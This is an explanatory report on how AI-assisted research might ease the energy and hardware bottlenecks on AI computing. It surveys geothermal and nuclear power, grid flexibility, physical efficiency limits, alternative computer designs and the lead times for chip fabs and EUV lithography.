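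AI's best-documented contribution to geothermal power is helping to find sites. In December 2025 the startup Zanskar announced that its models had helped it find a geothermal reservoir in Nevada with no signs at the surface. It described this as the first commercially viable discovery of its kind by a company in more than 30 years. The reservoir is natural, so the method does not directly solve the problems of enhanced geothermal power. Drilling is also still needed to show how much power a site can sustain. If the method works repeatedly, it could lead to new conventional plants of tens of megawatts each around 2030.

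Nuclear fission already supplies electricity, and data centre companies want more of it. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that conditional deals with small modular reactor projects rose from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW. Google and Kairos Power, for example, aim to start operating a 50 MW reactor in Tennessee in 2030. Such deals are evidence of demand, but many of the reactors may never be built.

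AI has mostly helped nuclear companies with documents. In 2025 the Idaho National Laboratory began working with Microsoft on software that assembles the safety reports needed for a permit, which engineers then check. This could save months, but the last two large reactors completed in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service about seven years late, mainly because of construction problems. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, is working with Google on AI tools for planning construction. If these tools worked on real sites, they could save more time than the licensing software, but the amount can't be measured until a reactor is finished.

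### Better use of existing grids

Power grids have to meet demand on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could meet 76 GW of new demand if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% at peak times, the equivalent of switching off for 22 hours a year. The 76 GW is a theoretical maximum, because the spare capacity may not be where developers want to build, and local wires may already be full.

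A 2025 field test in Phoenix, Arizona, suggests that the necessary cuts are feasible. Software from the startup Emerald AI and its partners slowed or paused less urgent AI jobs on a cluster of 256 graphics processors. This reduced the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours, while the most important jobs kept their promised speed. Scaling this up to a site with hundreds of thousands of processors is mostly an engineering and contractual problem. Utilities could reward such flexibility by connecting flexible sites to the grid sooner, so it could start freeing power within a few years.

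Grid operators can also send more power through existing lines. A line's temperature limits how much current it can safely carry, so it can carry more in wind or cold weather. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that better sensors and AI-based management could add up to 175 GW of transmission capacity without new lines. Much of this potential capacity is far from any data centre.

Data centres have already made some of the easy energy savings. In 2016 DeepMind reported that its AI system had cut cooling energy at a Google data centre by 40%. Epoch AI puts cooling and other overheads in a modern data centre at only 14% of the electricity that the computing equipment uses. Even if all of that overhead were cooling, another 40% cut would free enough electricity to run only about 5% more computing equipment.

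The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035 if companies and governments remove the obstacles to adopting them. That is about 3,600 TWh, several times the electricity that data centres will use in 2030. But the savings include fuel for factories, buildings and vehicles, and saving diesel in lorries does not give a data centre a grid connection. The energy industry has also been slow to use AI, according to an IEA survey in which companies named a lack of digital skills as the main barrier.

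| Option | AI's documented contribution | Size so far | When it could add power for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Plasma control, faster simulation | Short experiments, no electricity | 2030s at the earliest for more than a few plants |
| Solar cells | Better molecules for perovskite cells | About two percentage points in the laboratory | 2030s for AI-designed materials |
| Batteries | Faster testing, one prototype material | About 30 times faster in one stage of testing | Now for existing types, 2030s for new materials |
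| Geothermal | Finding hidden reservoirs | One announced discovery | Around 2030 |
| Fission | Licensing documents, construction planning | No measured effect on a finished plant | 2030s |
| Existing grids | Shifting AI work away from peak times | 25% less power for three hours in one test | Within a few years |

The options that could help soonest involve the least scientific discovery. Flexible data centres and better management of power lines need software and new contracts, while the largest potential gains from scientific discovery depend on plants that companies have not built yet.

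### The Genesis Mission

The US government also wants to speed up the slower options. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the DOE in charge. The department's 17 national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of experimental data, which the order directs it to combine with AI models and robotic laboratories in a single platform. The stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Doubling productivity in ten years would require steady growth of about 7% a year.

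In December 2025 the DOE announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It also announced more than $320 million for AI tools, data and automated laboratories. In February 2026 it published 26 scientific and technological challenges. They include fusion, fission, the electricity grid and microelectronics, so the mission covers both the energy and chip parts of the loop. In March it offered a further $293 million for teams to work on the challenges.

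These were all inputs to research. The order also called for an initial demonstration on at least one challenge within 270 days, by August 2026. That would show that the laboratories' data and models work together, but not, by itself, that research had become more productive. To show that, the department would need a baseline, such as the time and money that comparable projects took without the platform, and would have to separate the effect of AI from that of extra funding and new supercomputers.

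The challenge for fission has one of the more concrete targets, which is to complete nuclear projects at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. Each reactor at Vogtle took about ten years to build. At twice that speed, a reactor started in 2027 would begin supplying electricity around 2032.

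## Could AI-assisted science lead to a different kind of computer?

A data centre operator who cannot get more electricity can still try to get more computing from each joule. Compute per watt has recently grown by about 40% a year. Physics limits how far this can go, and ordinary silicon chips will probably stop improving long before they reach that limit. Other kinds of computer might get closer to it, and researchers have built small versions of most of them.

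### How much room does physics leave?

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. Its entropy, a measure of how many states it might be in, is then k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting the cell to 0 leaves only one possible state, so the cell loses this entropy. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, heat Q raises their entropy by Q/T, which gives

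Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this Landauer limit is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Comparing this with a chip requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten for an 8-bit operation, because the operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, which discards eight bits, and the intermediate steps discard a few more. The minimum energy per operation is then 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. According to Nvidia, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin processors can perform 7 × 10²⁰ such operations per second. That is 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about five million times the minimum.

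Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much of this gap chips of today's type could close. They added up the energy for switching transistors and the energy for charging the wires between them. Per operation, the wires need

E = c × L × N × V²

where c is the electrical capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged, and V is the supply voltage. The capacitance has barely changed since 2007. Voltage offers more room because it enters as a square, so a drop from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would save 98% of this energy. But even an ideal silicon transistor of the usual kind needs 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, so at very low voltages "on" and "off" become hard to tell apart.

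Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that ordinary silicon could become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times. The table converts their estimate to 8-bit operations, using their assumption that energy grows with the square of the number of bits.

| Computer | Energy per 8-bit operation | Efficiency compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin data centre, at its rated speed | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ J | 1 |
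| Ordinary silicon at its estimated limit | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | About 170 times |
| Ten reliable bit erasures | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | About 75,000 times |
| Ten bit erasures at the Landauer limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ J | About 5 million times |

Forethought uses the same reasoning to estimate two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm and six in total. The first figure comes directly from Ho and colleagues, so it is not an independent estimate. The second is an upper limit that a working computer is unlikely to approach. Heat can randomly flip a bit with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. If only one bit in 10²⁰ may flip, E has to be about 46 kT, or 66 times the Landauer limit, and ordinary circuits lose this energy as heat at every switch. Even at that error rate, a Rubin processor that erased ten bits per operation would make an error about every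 ten minutes.

Faster computation also takes more energy, and only an infinitely slow computation can reach the limit (*Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, 2026). Ten erasures per operation is also very low, since Ho and colleagues estimate that even a highly optimised 4-bit multiplier switches about 30 transistors.

At 1.4 times a year, a 170-fold improvement would take about 15 years, so silicon's limit is not an immediate obstacle. If AI tripled the pace, it would take about five years.

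### Why a better device may not make a better computer

Most of the alternatives make arithmetic cheaper, but arithmetic is often a small part of the energy bill. In Ho and colleagues' figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). Fetching one bit from a chip's external memory takes about 5 pJ, so a 16-bit number costs 80 pJ, more than 500 times as much as the operation that uses it. If the chip uses each number n times before fetching another, the energy per operation is

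E = 0.15 + 80/n picojoules

With n = 500, arithmetic and memory use about the same amount of energy, so a device that did the arithmetic without using any energy would save half of the total. With n = 50, it would save only 9%.

Many new devices also need converters, because they represent numbers as voltages or the brightness of light, while the rest of the computer stores them as bits. A converter's energy use roughly doubles with each extra bit of precision, so an 8-bit converter uses about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. Converters can therefore use up all the energy the device saves.

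Software is another obstacle, because programmers have spent years adapting AI code to graphics processors. *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year plan by researchers from universities and companies including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, warns that poor software support leaves unconventional hardware severely underused (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026). It also notes that AI models change within months while hardware takes years to develop. AI may help a good deal with the software, since it can already write fast kernels for unfamiliar chips, but it cannot help if a device is unable to perform the operations in a new kind of model.

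Silicon also keeps improving while engineers develop the alternative. If its efficiency grows 1.4 times a year, it becomes 29 times as efficient in ten years, so a laboratory device that is ten times better today may be obsolete by the time it is ready for use. Chen and colleagues aim for a 1,000-fold gain in ten years, or about a doubling every year. They expect it to come from AI models, memory, chips and software together, which is more realistic than relying on a single device.

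### Computing with light

In an optical chip, the brightness or phase of light represents a number. A component that dims the light multiplies the number by a weight, and a detector that collects several beams adds the results. An electronic chip has to pay for each of the N² multiplications when it multiplies an N × N matrix by a list of N numbers. In the optical chip, these happen as the light passes through, and most of the energy goes into converting the N inputs and N outputs. Leaving out the laser and the memory, the energy per multiplication is

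E = (e_in + e_out)/N + e_w/M

where e_in and e_out are the energies for converting one input and one output, e_w is the energy for setting one weight, and M is the number of lists that use the weights before they change. Suppose each of these energies is 1 pJ and N is 128. If the weights stay in place for 1,000 lists, a multiplication costs 0.017 pJ. If they change after every list, it costs about 60 times as much.

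Early optical designs suited image recognition, in which the weights stay the same. Attention in language models multiplies two matrices that both depend on the text, so M can be very small. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) concludes that one leading design, a mesh of interferometers, cannot run attention in practice. Calculating the mesh's settings for a 12 × 12 matrix takes about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. *Building What Comes Next*, from the American company Lightmatter, reports that its optical chip completes a multiplication in 200 picoseconds. A mesh that fast could do 7.5 million multiplications in the time it takes to calculate new settings. Other designs represent numbers by brightness, which cannot be negative, so they may need up to four multiplications in place of one.

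Lightmatter's chip avoids the slow settings by keeping the weights in electronic form, and it contains 50 billion transistors alongside about 200,000 optical components. It has run standard programs for recognising images and classifying text almost as accurately as electronic chips do. It has also run a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that it performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power, or about 1.2 pJ per operation. Nvidia's figures for a whole Rubin data centre imply about 0.6 pJ, although the two systems use different 16-bit formats. The chip is impressive evidence that optical computers can run real AI models, but it does not yet save energy.

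A better-designed optical chip might use less energy than an electronic one. In a simulation by Zhu and colleagues, an optical chip designed for attention used less energy per operation than Nvidia's B200, the generation before Rubin. Some of the researchers developed both the chip design and the simulator. The result also applies only to 8-bit numbers, because the converters between digital and analog signals use much more energy at higher precision. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another modelling study, in which optical hardware saved energy mainly for large models that process many inputs at once.

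AI contributes to optical computing mostly by helping design components. In inverse design, an engineer specifies how a component should split or bend light, and a program repeatedly adjusts the component's shape until a simulation shows the right behaviour. Neural networks can replace much of the slow simulation. *Democratizing Electronic-Photonic AI Systems* (2026) presents open-source tools that extend this approach from single components to whole systems. Smaller components allow more computing per chip, but converters and memory limit the energy savings, so designing the whole system well matters more than perfecting a single component.

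Light is already more useful for moving data than for computing. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) calls the company's optical processor a look ahead and says today's problem is connecting millions of chips. Lightmatter's optical connector, the Passage M1000, can carry 114 trillion bits per second.

Headlines do not always make this distinction. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, July 2026) describes a Peking University system that uses light only to link ordinary electronic chips. Each chip processes one layer of a neural network and sends the result straight to the next chip. The system processed 1,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels in 105 microseconds, compared with 15.6 milliseconds for a graphics processor, according to CNews' *Китай придумал, как разогнать нейросети в 100 раз, сократив потребление энергии* (2026). Much of the gain came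 from not storing intermediate results in external memory, which is easy here because a network for such small images is itself small.

### Memory that does the arithmetic

Analogue in-memory computing avoids fetching the weights at all. Each memory cell stores a weight as its electrical conductance, G. A voltage V across the cell produces a current G × V, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire:

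I_j = Σ G_ij × V_i

A grid of cells thus stores a matrix and multiplies it by a list of numbers in the same place. In 2023 IBM researchers described in *Nature Electronics* a chip with 64 grids of 256 × 256 cells. It recognised small images with 92.8% accuracy and, in its less precise mode, used about 0.10 pJ per 8-bit operation. The Rubin data centre uses 0.14 pJ, including networking and cooling. But IBM made its chip with 14-nanometre technology, several generations old, so the method may have more potential than this comparison suggests.

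Capacity is a bigger problem, because the chip holds about 4.2 million weights and a model with a trillion weights would need some 240,000 chips. The stored values also change slightly with temperature and time. Chen and colleagues write that noise, drift and uneven response "remain largely unresolved barriers" to large grids in many of the new memory technologies. Researchers can adapt a neural network to the device by training it with artificial noise so that it tolerates such errors. Attention is difficult here too, because it requires rewriting the cells, which is slow and wears some of them out.

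The human brain also keeps memory and processing together, and runs on about 20 watts. Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips imitate its neurons, which send a brief signal when something happens and otherwise stay mostly silent. Intel's Loihi 2 chip has a million artificial neurons and 120 million connections. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of these chips into a research system, Hala Point, which has 1.15 billion neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. Such chips work best when little changes from one moment to the next, as in video of an empty corridor. Language models keep most of their artificial neurons active, which leaves less idle time in which to save energy. Good training methods for brain-inspired networks are also still rare.

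IBM's NorthPole borrows only the idea of keeping memory beside the processing circuits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that it is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 on vision tasks. NorthPole is digital and needs no converters, so it is closer to practical use than most alternatives. However, it has only 224 megabytes of memory, less than a thousandth of a Rubin processor's capacity.

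A newer proposal, thermodynamic computing, would use random heat motion as part of the calculation. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) describes how to train a simulated machine to recognise handwritten digits, and projects that a physical version, which nobody has built, would use less than a ten-millionth of the energy of digital hardware. The projection assumes that the connections between the machine's parts are fixed and so use no energy during operation. Recognising digits is also a tiny task by current standards.

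### Superconducting and reversible circuits

Superconductors carry current without resistance, and switches made from them can run at tens of gigahertz with very little energy. They have to be extremely cold, usually about 4 K. Removing heat Q at temperature T_c and releasing it at room temperature T_h takes work of at least

W = Q × (T_h − T_c)/T_c

At 4 K, an ideal refrigerator needs about 74 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, and real ones need several hundred or more. Cooling also doesn't reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit, which is set by Landauer's principle. Erasing a bit at 4 K can release as little as kT_c ln 2 of heat, but the work of an ideal refrigerator brings the total to kT_h ln 2, the same as at room temperature.

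Existing semiconductor chips use so much more energy than the Landauer limit that superconducting chips could still save a lot of energy. In 2020, researchers at Yokohama National University demonstrated a 4-bit processor with more than 20,000 superconducting switches. They estimated that its technology would use about 80 times less energy than a modern semiconductor chip, including the energy for cooling. But an H100 has 80 billion transistors. Superconducting switches are much larger than transistors, and engineers lack a dense memory that works at the low temperatures these switches need.

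The Yokohama processor saves part of its energy by switching gradually, a technique that reversible computing takes further. Landauer's principle applies only to lost information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards, so in principle it can recover most of its energy. An ordinary circuit charges a wire abruptly and loses ½CV², where C is the wire's capacitance. If the circuit instead raises the voltage steadily over a time τ, it loses only about

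E = (RC/τ) × CV²

where R is the resistance and τ is much longer than RC. Taking twice as long halves the loss. The start-up Vaire Computing has reported recovering some of the energy in a test chip.

The slower speed is a serious drawback when chips cost more than electricity. In the typical data centre described earlier, electricity was 7% of the total cost. If its chips ran at half speed and used half the energy per operation, each operation would cost about 90% more. An operator with a fixed power supply could get twice the compute, but would have to buy four times as many chips. The opinion piece *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* suggests that reversible computing makes more sense in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to remove.

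AI has had no prominent success in either field. It could help with reversible circuits, since converting a design to reversible form is a large but well-defined problem whose solutions software can check.

### Quantum computers and AI decoders

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. An algorithm makes the possible answers interfere so that wrong ones tend to cancel out. This makes quantum computers far faster than ordinary computers at a few problems, such as factoring large numbers and probably simulating some molecules. Researchers know of no such advantage for training or running large language models, and loading a trillion weights into a quantum computer could take longer than the calculation itself.

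The best quantum method for searching through N possibilities takes roughly √N steps instead of N. Suppose a quantum step takes 10 microseconds and an ordinary AI chip checks 10¹⁵ possibilities per second. The quantum computer is faster only if there are more than 10²⁰ possibilities, and a search of that size takes either machine more than a day. Adding a second AI chip would make the ordinary computers faster again at that size.

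Qubits also make errors far too often, so engineers spread the information of one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. Repeated measurements give clues about where errors have occurred, and a program called a decoder uses them to infer the errors. In December 2024 Google published results from its Willow processor, in which larger error-correcting codes reduced errors, as theory predicts, and each step up in size more than halved the error rate. With 101 qubits, the logical qubit had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle. If the trend continues, a rate of one in a million will take 1,457 physical qubits per logical qubit, and long calculations need far lower rates.

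Decoding is one of AI's most direct contributions to a new kind of computer. Google DeepMind trained AlphaQubit, a neural network, on simulated errors and then on data from an earlier Google processor. In 2024 its developers reported that it made 6% fewer errors than a very accurate but slow conventional decoder, and 30% fewer than a fast one. AlphaQubit was also too slow to keep up with a superconducting quantum computer, which completes a cycle in about a microsecond. In December 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaQubit 2 could decode each cycle in under a microsecond for codes up to two sizes larger than Willow's biggest.

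A better decoder would modestly reduce the number of physical qubits a quantum computer needs. If it reduces errors by 30% regardless of the code's size, a logical qubit that would have needed 1,457 physical qubits needs about 1,350. The saving could be larger if the decoder's advantage grows with the size of the code. Better qubits would help more, but making them requires physical experiments.

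Cooling also takes energy. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), a speculative paper about AI's waste heat, points to machines that operate at 0.015 K, where even an ideal refrigerator needs 20,000 joules of work to remove each joule of heat. Quantum processors release little heat at that temperature, so the cooling requirement does not rule them out, but it makes such machines poorly suited to computing in bulk.

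A quantum computer is more likely to help AI indirectly. It might calculate the properties of materials that conventional programs handle badly. Chip researchers could use those results, while AI itself would still run on ordinary chips.

### Living neurons and DNA

Some researchers compute with living neurons instead of imitating them. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs and academic partners described DishBrain, a layer of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons grown on electrodes. Electrical signals to the neurons indicated the ball's position in the video game Pong, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. Within five minutes the cultures kept the ball in play longer than control groups, though they played badly by human standards.

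Researchers at Indiana University connected a small lump of human brain tissue to conventional software and used it to identify which of eight people had spoken a vowel. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% after two days of training. Ordinary software does this far better, and the tissue needs a supply of nutrients.

These systems have not matched the brain's low power consumption. Cortical Labs began selling a self-contained unit, the CL1, in 2025. A rack of 30 reportedly draws 850 to 1,000 watts, or around 30 watts per unit, mostly to run the electronics and keep the cells alive. A human brain uses less power than one unit, though it has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a DishBrain culture. The cells in a CL1 survive for up to six months, and nobody can copy what one culture has learned into another, whereas copying an AI model takes minutes. For now these systems are more promising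 for studying drugs and diseases than for running AI.

DNA could store data very densely. It has four chemical letters, so each can represent two bits. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski stored 2.14 megabytes with a method that could in principle fit 215 million gigabytes into a gram. Making the DNA for those 2.14 megabytes cost about $7,000, and reading it cost another $2,000. DNA storage is as far from practical in speed as it is in cost. In 2019 Microsoft and the University of Washington demonstrated a fully automatic system that took 21 hours to write and read back the five-byte word "hello". By comparison, the memory of a single Rubin processor delivers more than 19 trillion bytes per second.

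DNA could store archives that people rarely open, such as old training data, but it cannot replace the memory that limits AI chips. AI has helped with reading the stored data. Sequencing machines produce many imperfect copies of each strand, and software has to reconstruct the original from them. In 2025, researchers at the Technion in Israel reported that their neural network, DNAformer, did this up to 3,200 times as fast as the most accurate earlier method. Writing data remains slow and expensive because a machine has to build each strand chemically, one letter at a time.

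## How long does a discovery take to become installed computing power?

How long a discovery takes to become installed computing power depends mostly on how much of the industry has to change. A new circuit can use existing factories, but a new material needs a new manufacturing process, and a new kind of lithography needs machines that nobody has built yet. OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Hafnium oxide took about 11 years to get from a short list of candidate materials to a processor on sale. Several alternatives to silicon already work in the laboratory, but hardly any AI runs on them.

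### How long each step takes

Even a new circuit takes months to manufacture and test. Wang's article on chip design agents cites 2021 industry figures of about 12 weeks to process an average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Engineers then test whether the chip works at different temperatures and voltages, and with real software. OpenAI was still qualifying its Jalapeño chip for production two months after it had working samples.

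A serious design mistake means another manufacturing run. In the industry survey that Wang cites, 86% of custom chip projects failed on the first run. If each of these needs one more run that adds six months, the average delay across all projects is about five months. Better checks that halved the failures would save about two and a half months, which would outweigh a slightly slower design stage. Wang suggests that avoiding repeat runs may matter more than speeding up any single step.

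New factories, or fabs, take longer. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, found that about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. This excludes permitting, which can take 12 to 18 months for a large American fab, according to a 2017 finding in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. In remarks that the trade site SemiWiki reported in 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production.

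In the 2010s, new fabs took an average of 918 days in the United States and 642 in Taiwan. Chipmakers buy much the same machines in both places, so most of the nine-month gap probably comes from regulation, labour and building practice. Matching the Taiwanese average would save a typical American project those nine months without any help from AI.

Data centres can be built faster. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia processors in a disused factory in Memphis, which by its own account took about four months. It used mobile gas generators because the grid connection was too small. A large new building more often takes one to two years. Grid connections can take longer. The utility Dominion Energy warned in 2024 that large data centres in northern Virginia might wait up to seven years to be connected.

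| Step | Duration |
|---|---|
| Laboratory result to mass production | 11 years for hafnium oxide, 33 for extreme ultraviolet lithography |
| Chip design to tape-out | 9 months claimed for Jalapeño, usually 18–24 |
| Processing the wafers of an advanced chip | 3–5 months |
| Permits for a large American fab | 12–18 months |
| Building a fab | 2–3 years |
| Bringing it to full production | 1–2 years |
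| Building a data centre | 4 months to 2 years |
| Connecting it to the grid | Up to 7 years |

### Steps that overlap

Adding up these durations would overstate the total, because companies do much of the work in parallel. TSMC is building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, up from four or five in the past, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. A chipmaker can also build a fab while still developing the process, and a data centre operator can apply for power before the chips exist.

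Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design, while the fab that will make it takes 30 months to build. Production and installation take another 12 months. Meanwhile, the data centre waits 48 months for a grid connection. The chips are ready to run after

max(max(24, 30) + 12, 48) = 48 months

If AI cut the design time from 24 months to 2.4, the total would still be 48 months. Halving the wait for power would reduce it to 42 months, at which point the fab would be the limiting step. AI may therefore save a lot of work without getting the system finished any sooner.

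### What faster thinking can save

If a discovery needs a new fab and no steps overlap, the whole path takes 60 months: 20 for thought and design, 24 to build the fab, 12 to reach full production, and 4 to process the wafers. If AI makes thought and design ten times faster, they take 2 months and the path takes 42, a 1.4-fold gain. The path would still take 40 months if thought and design took no time.

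As with a faster kernel, the gain depends heavily on how much of the total time the faster part takes up:

| Thought and design, out of 60 months | New total if they are ten times faster | Gain | Gain if they take no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 51 months | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 20 months | 42 months | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 30 months | 33 months | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 40 months | 24 months | 2.5-fold | 3-fold |
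| 50 months | 15 months | 4-fold | 6-fold |

Much of the time needed to produce a new chip in an existing fab goes to thinking and design. If design takes 20 months, making the wafers takes 4, and testing and installation take 6, design is two thirds of the total. Making design ten times faster cuts the total from 30 months to 12. AI can therefore speed up improvements most when they need no new construction. Many of these improvements are modest, though. The circuit savings in AMD's chips, for example, were worth a few months of ordinary progress at most.

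Wang makes a similar calculation for a custom chip. He assumes that AI makes design four times as fast and verification twice as fast, but speeds up manufacturing by only 3%. With smaller gains in the other stages, the whole project becomes about 1.5 times as fast. He chose the inputs for illustration, so the result is not a forecast.

A path that is 1.4 times as fast would deliver each chip generation sooner, but chips would not improve 1.4 times as fast. Chip companies work on several generations at once, which is how Nvidia can release a new one about every year although each takes longer to develop. If new generations still appear once a year and bring the usual gains, shortening the path by 18 months puts chips 18 months ahead of schedule. Their price-performance would be about 57% higher at any given date but would still grow at the usual rate of 1.35 times a year.

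Lasting acceleration requires chip generations to arrive more often or improve more each time. AI could make each generation a bigger improvement even if the path stayed at 60 months, because engineers could compare many more designs in the same 20 months. But better AI that runs on the new chips can only influence designs that are still open when those chips arrive. The physical steps therefore set a minimum generation time, which prevents runaway growth.

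### Thirty-three years of extreme ultraviolet lithography

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography shows how long a discovery can take to reach the factory when it needs a new machine. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) follows its development from the first experiments to factory use. In 1986, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT presented early images to an audience that seemed unwilling to believe him. That year, reviewers rejected an American proposal, arguing that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres.

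By 1990, researchers at AT&T had printed patterns as small as 50 nanometres, according to *EUV Lithography*, an article on the role of particle accelerators in the technology. Chip factories could not print patterns that fine for more than another decade. The basic physics therefore worked within four years, and making the method fast and reliable enough for a factory took the other 29.

| Year | Milestone | Years since the last one |
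|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Kinoshita presents his first images | – |
| 1997 | Intel and partners form a consortium, which aims for a factory-ready machine in 2004 | 11 |
| 2006 | ASML ships prototypes | 9 |
| 2013 | ASML ships its first production system | 7 |
| 2019 | Products with EUV-made chips go on sale | 6 |

EUV lithography was difficult to engineer. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to guide it with nearly flawless mirrors in a vacuum. Lasers produce the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin every second. In the mid-2000s, engineers still had no light source bright and durable enough, no dependable supply of flawless masks, and no resist that was both sensitive and precise.

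Other delays came more from funding and competing methods than from physics. The US Department of Energy stopped funding its EUV programme in the 1990s, and an industry task force in 1997 ranked EUV behind three rival methods. Engineers then found ways to print smaller features with the older machines, which made EUV less urgent. Development also became so expensive that in 2012 ASML asked its customers for money. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each.

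AI might have helped to design the mirrors and simulate the tin plasma, but finding out how mirrors and light sources hold up over years of use would still have required tests on real machines. Even if AI had halved the 16 years between the consortium and the first production system, EUV would still have taken 25 years.

Even an improved version of a proven machine can take years to spread. ASML's High-NA systems, which collect light from a wider angle and can print finer details, became available in 2024, according to Yen's talk *EUV lithography*. *台积电法说会* (2026), Wallstreetcn's Chinese report on TSMC's October earnings call, explains that TSMC plans to start using them in 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. Some of TSMC's competitors are moving sooner, so the six-year gap is partly a business decision.

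### What was scarce in 2026?

In June 2026 TSMC's CEO, Wei, told shareholders that it would be "a long time" before the company could meet demand. Thubron (2026) reports in *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time"* that the shortage extended beyond TSMC's own fabs to chipmaking equipment, advanced packaging and power. TSMC had money to invest and planned to spend $60–64 billion that year, about 50% more than in 2025, but such investment takes years to produce chips.

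Memory was also in short supply. TheStreet's *TSMC CEO sends blunt message to memory chip rivals* reports that the price of DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. Manufacturers had moved production to the stacked memory that AI processors use, which earns several times as much per wafer. Making more AI memory left less for other computers. Total supply could grow quickly only if manufacturers got more memory from each wafer in their existing fabs.

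Advanced packaging joins processors and memory into one large component. TSMC mass-produces packages with five times the area that a lithography machine can print at once and is developing versions with 9 and 14 times that area. Larger packages hold more computing power but also use more packaging capacity.

The table separates what research could do about each shortage from what requires labour, capital or consent.

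| Shortage | What better science could do | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | Raise yields, store more per wafer, make AI models need less memory | Capital for fabs and equipment |
| Advanced packaging | Reduce defects, find simpler methods | Capital for plants and equipment |
| Power equipment | Design around scarce parts | Capital for factories, skilled labour |
| Grid connections | Speed up technical studies, make data centres flexible | Labour and capital for new lines, consent from regulators and landowners |
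| Permits | Prepare documents faster, reduce pollution | Consent from authorities and local people |

Memory and packaging are the best targets for research, because a better process can raise output from equipment that companies already own. Power equipment is a harder target. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that buyers waited about two and a half years for large transformers. Transformers are a mature technology, so more factories and trained workers would probably shorten that wait sooner than a discovery would.

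Getting a permit depends mostly on other people's consent. AI could draft an environmental report overnight, but a 60-day public consultation would still take 60 days. According to Thubron, slow environmental permits and a shortage of workers in Arizona have cast doubt on TSMC's plan to make 30% of its most advanced chips in the United States. Neither problem is caused by a lack of scientific knowledge.

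### Can simulation replace the experiments?

The 60-month example assumes that AI leaves the physical steps as slow as they are today. Forethought instead expects AI to speed up the steps with the shortest delays first, and the resulting progress to help shorten the others. For example, better simulations could let engineers find good factory settings before processing the first wafer.

In the example, AI has already cut the path to 42 months. If simulation also halved the 12 months needed to reach full production, the path would shrink to 36 months and the total gain would rise from 1.4-fold to 1.7-fold. Simulation would do little to shorten the 24 months of construction, because most of that time goes into physical building and installation.

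So far there is better evidence for faster calculation than for faster factories. Wang cites reports from Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys that some mask calculations now run 40 to 60 times as fast, but this does not speed up the machines that print the patterns. He also cites a 2026 industry analysis in which AI raised the throughput of factory equipment by 3–5% in selected uses. Even that gain may not deliver chips sooner if a different machine is the bottleneck.

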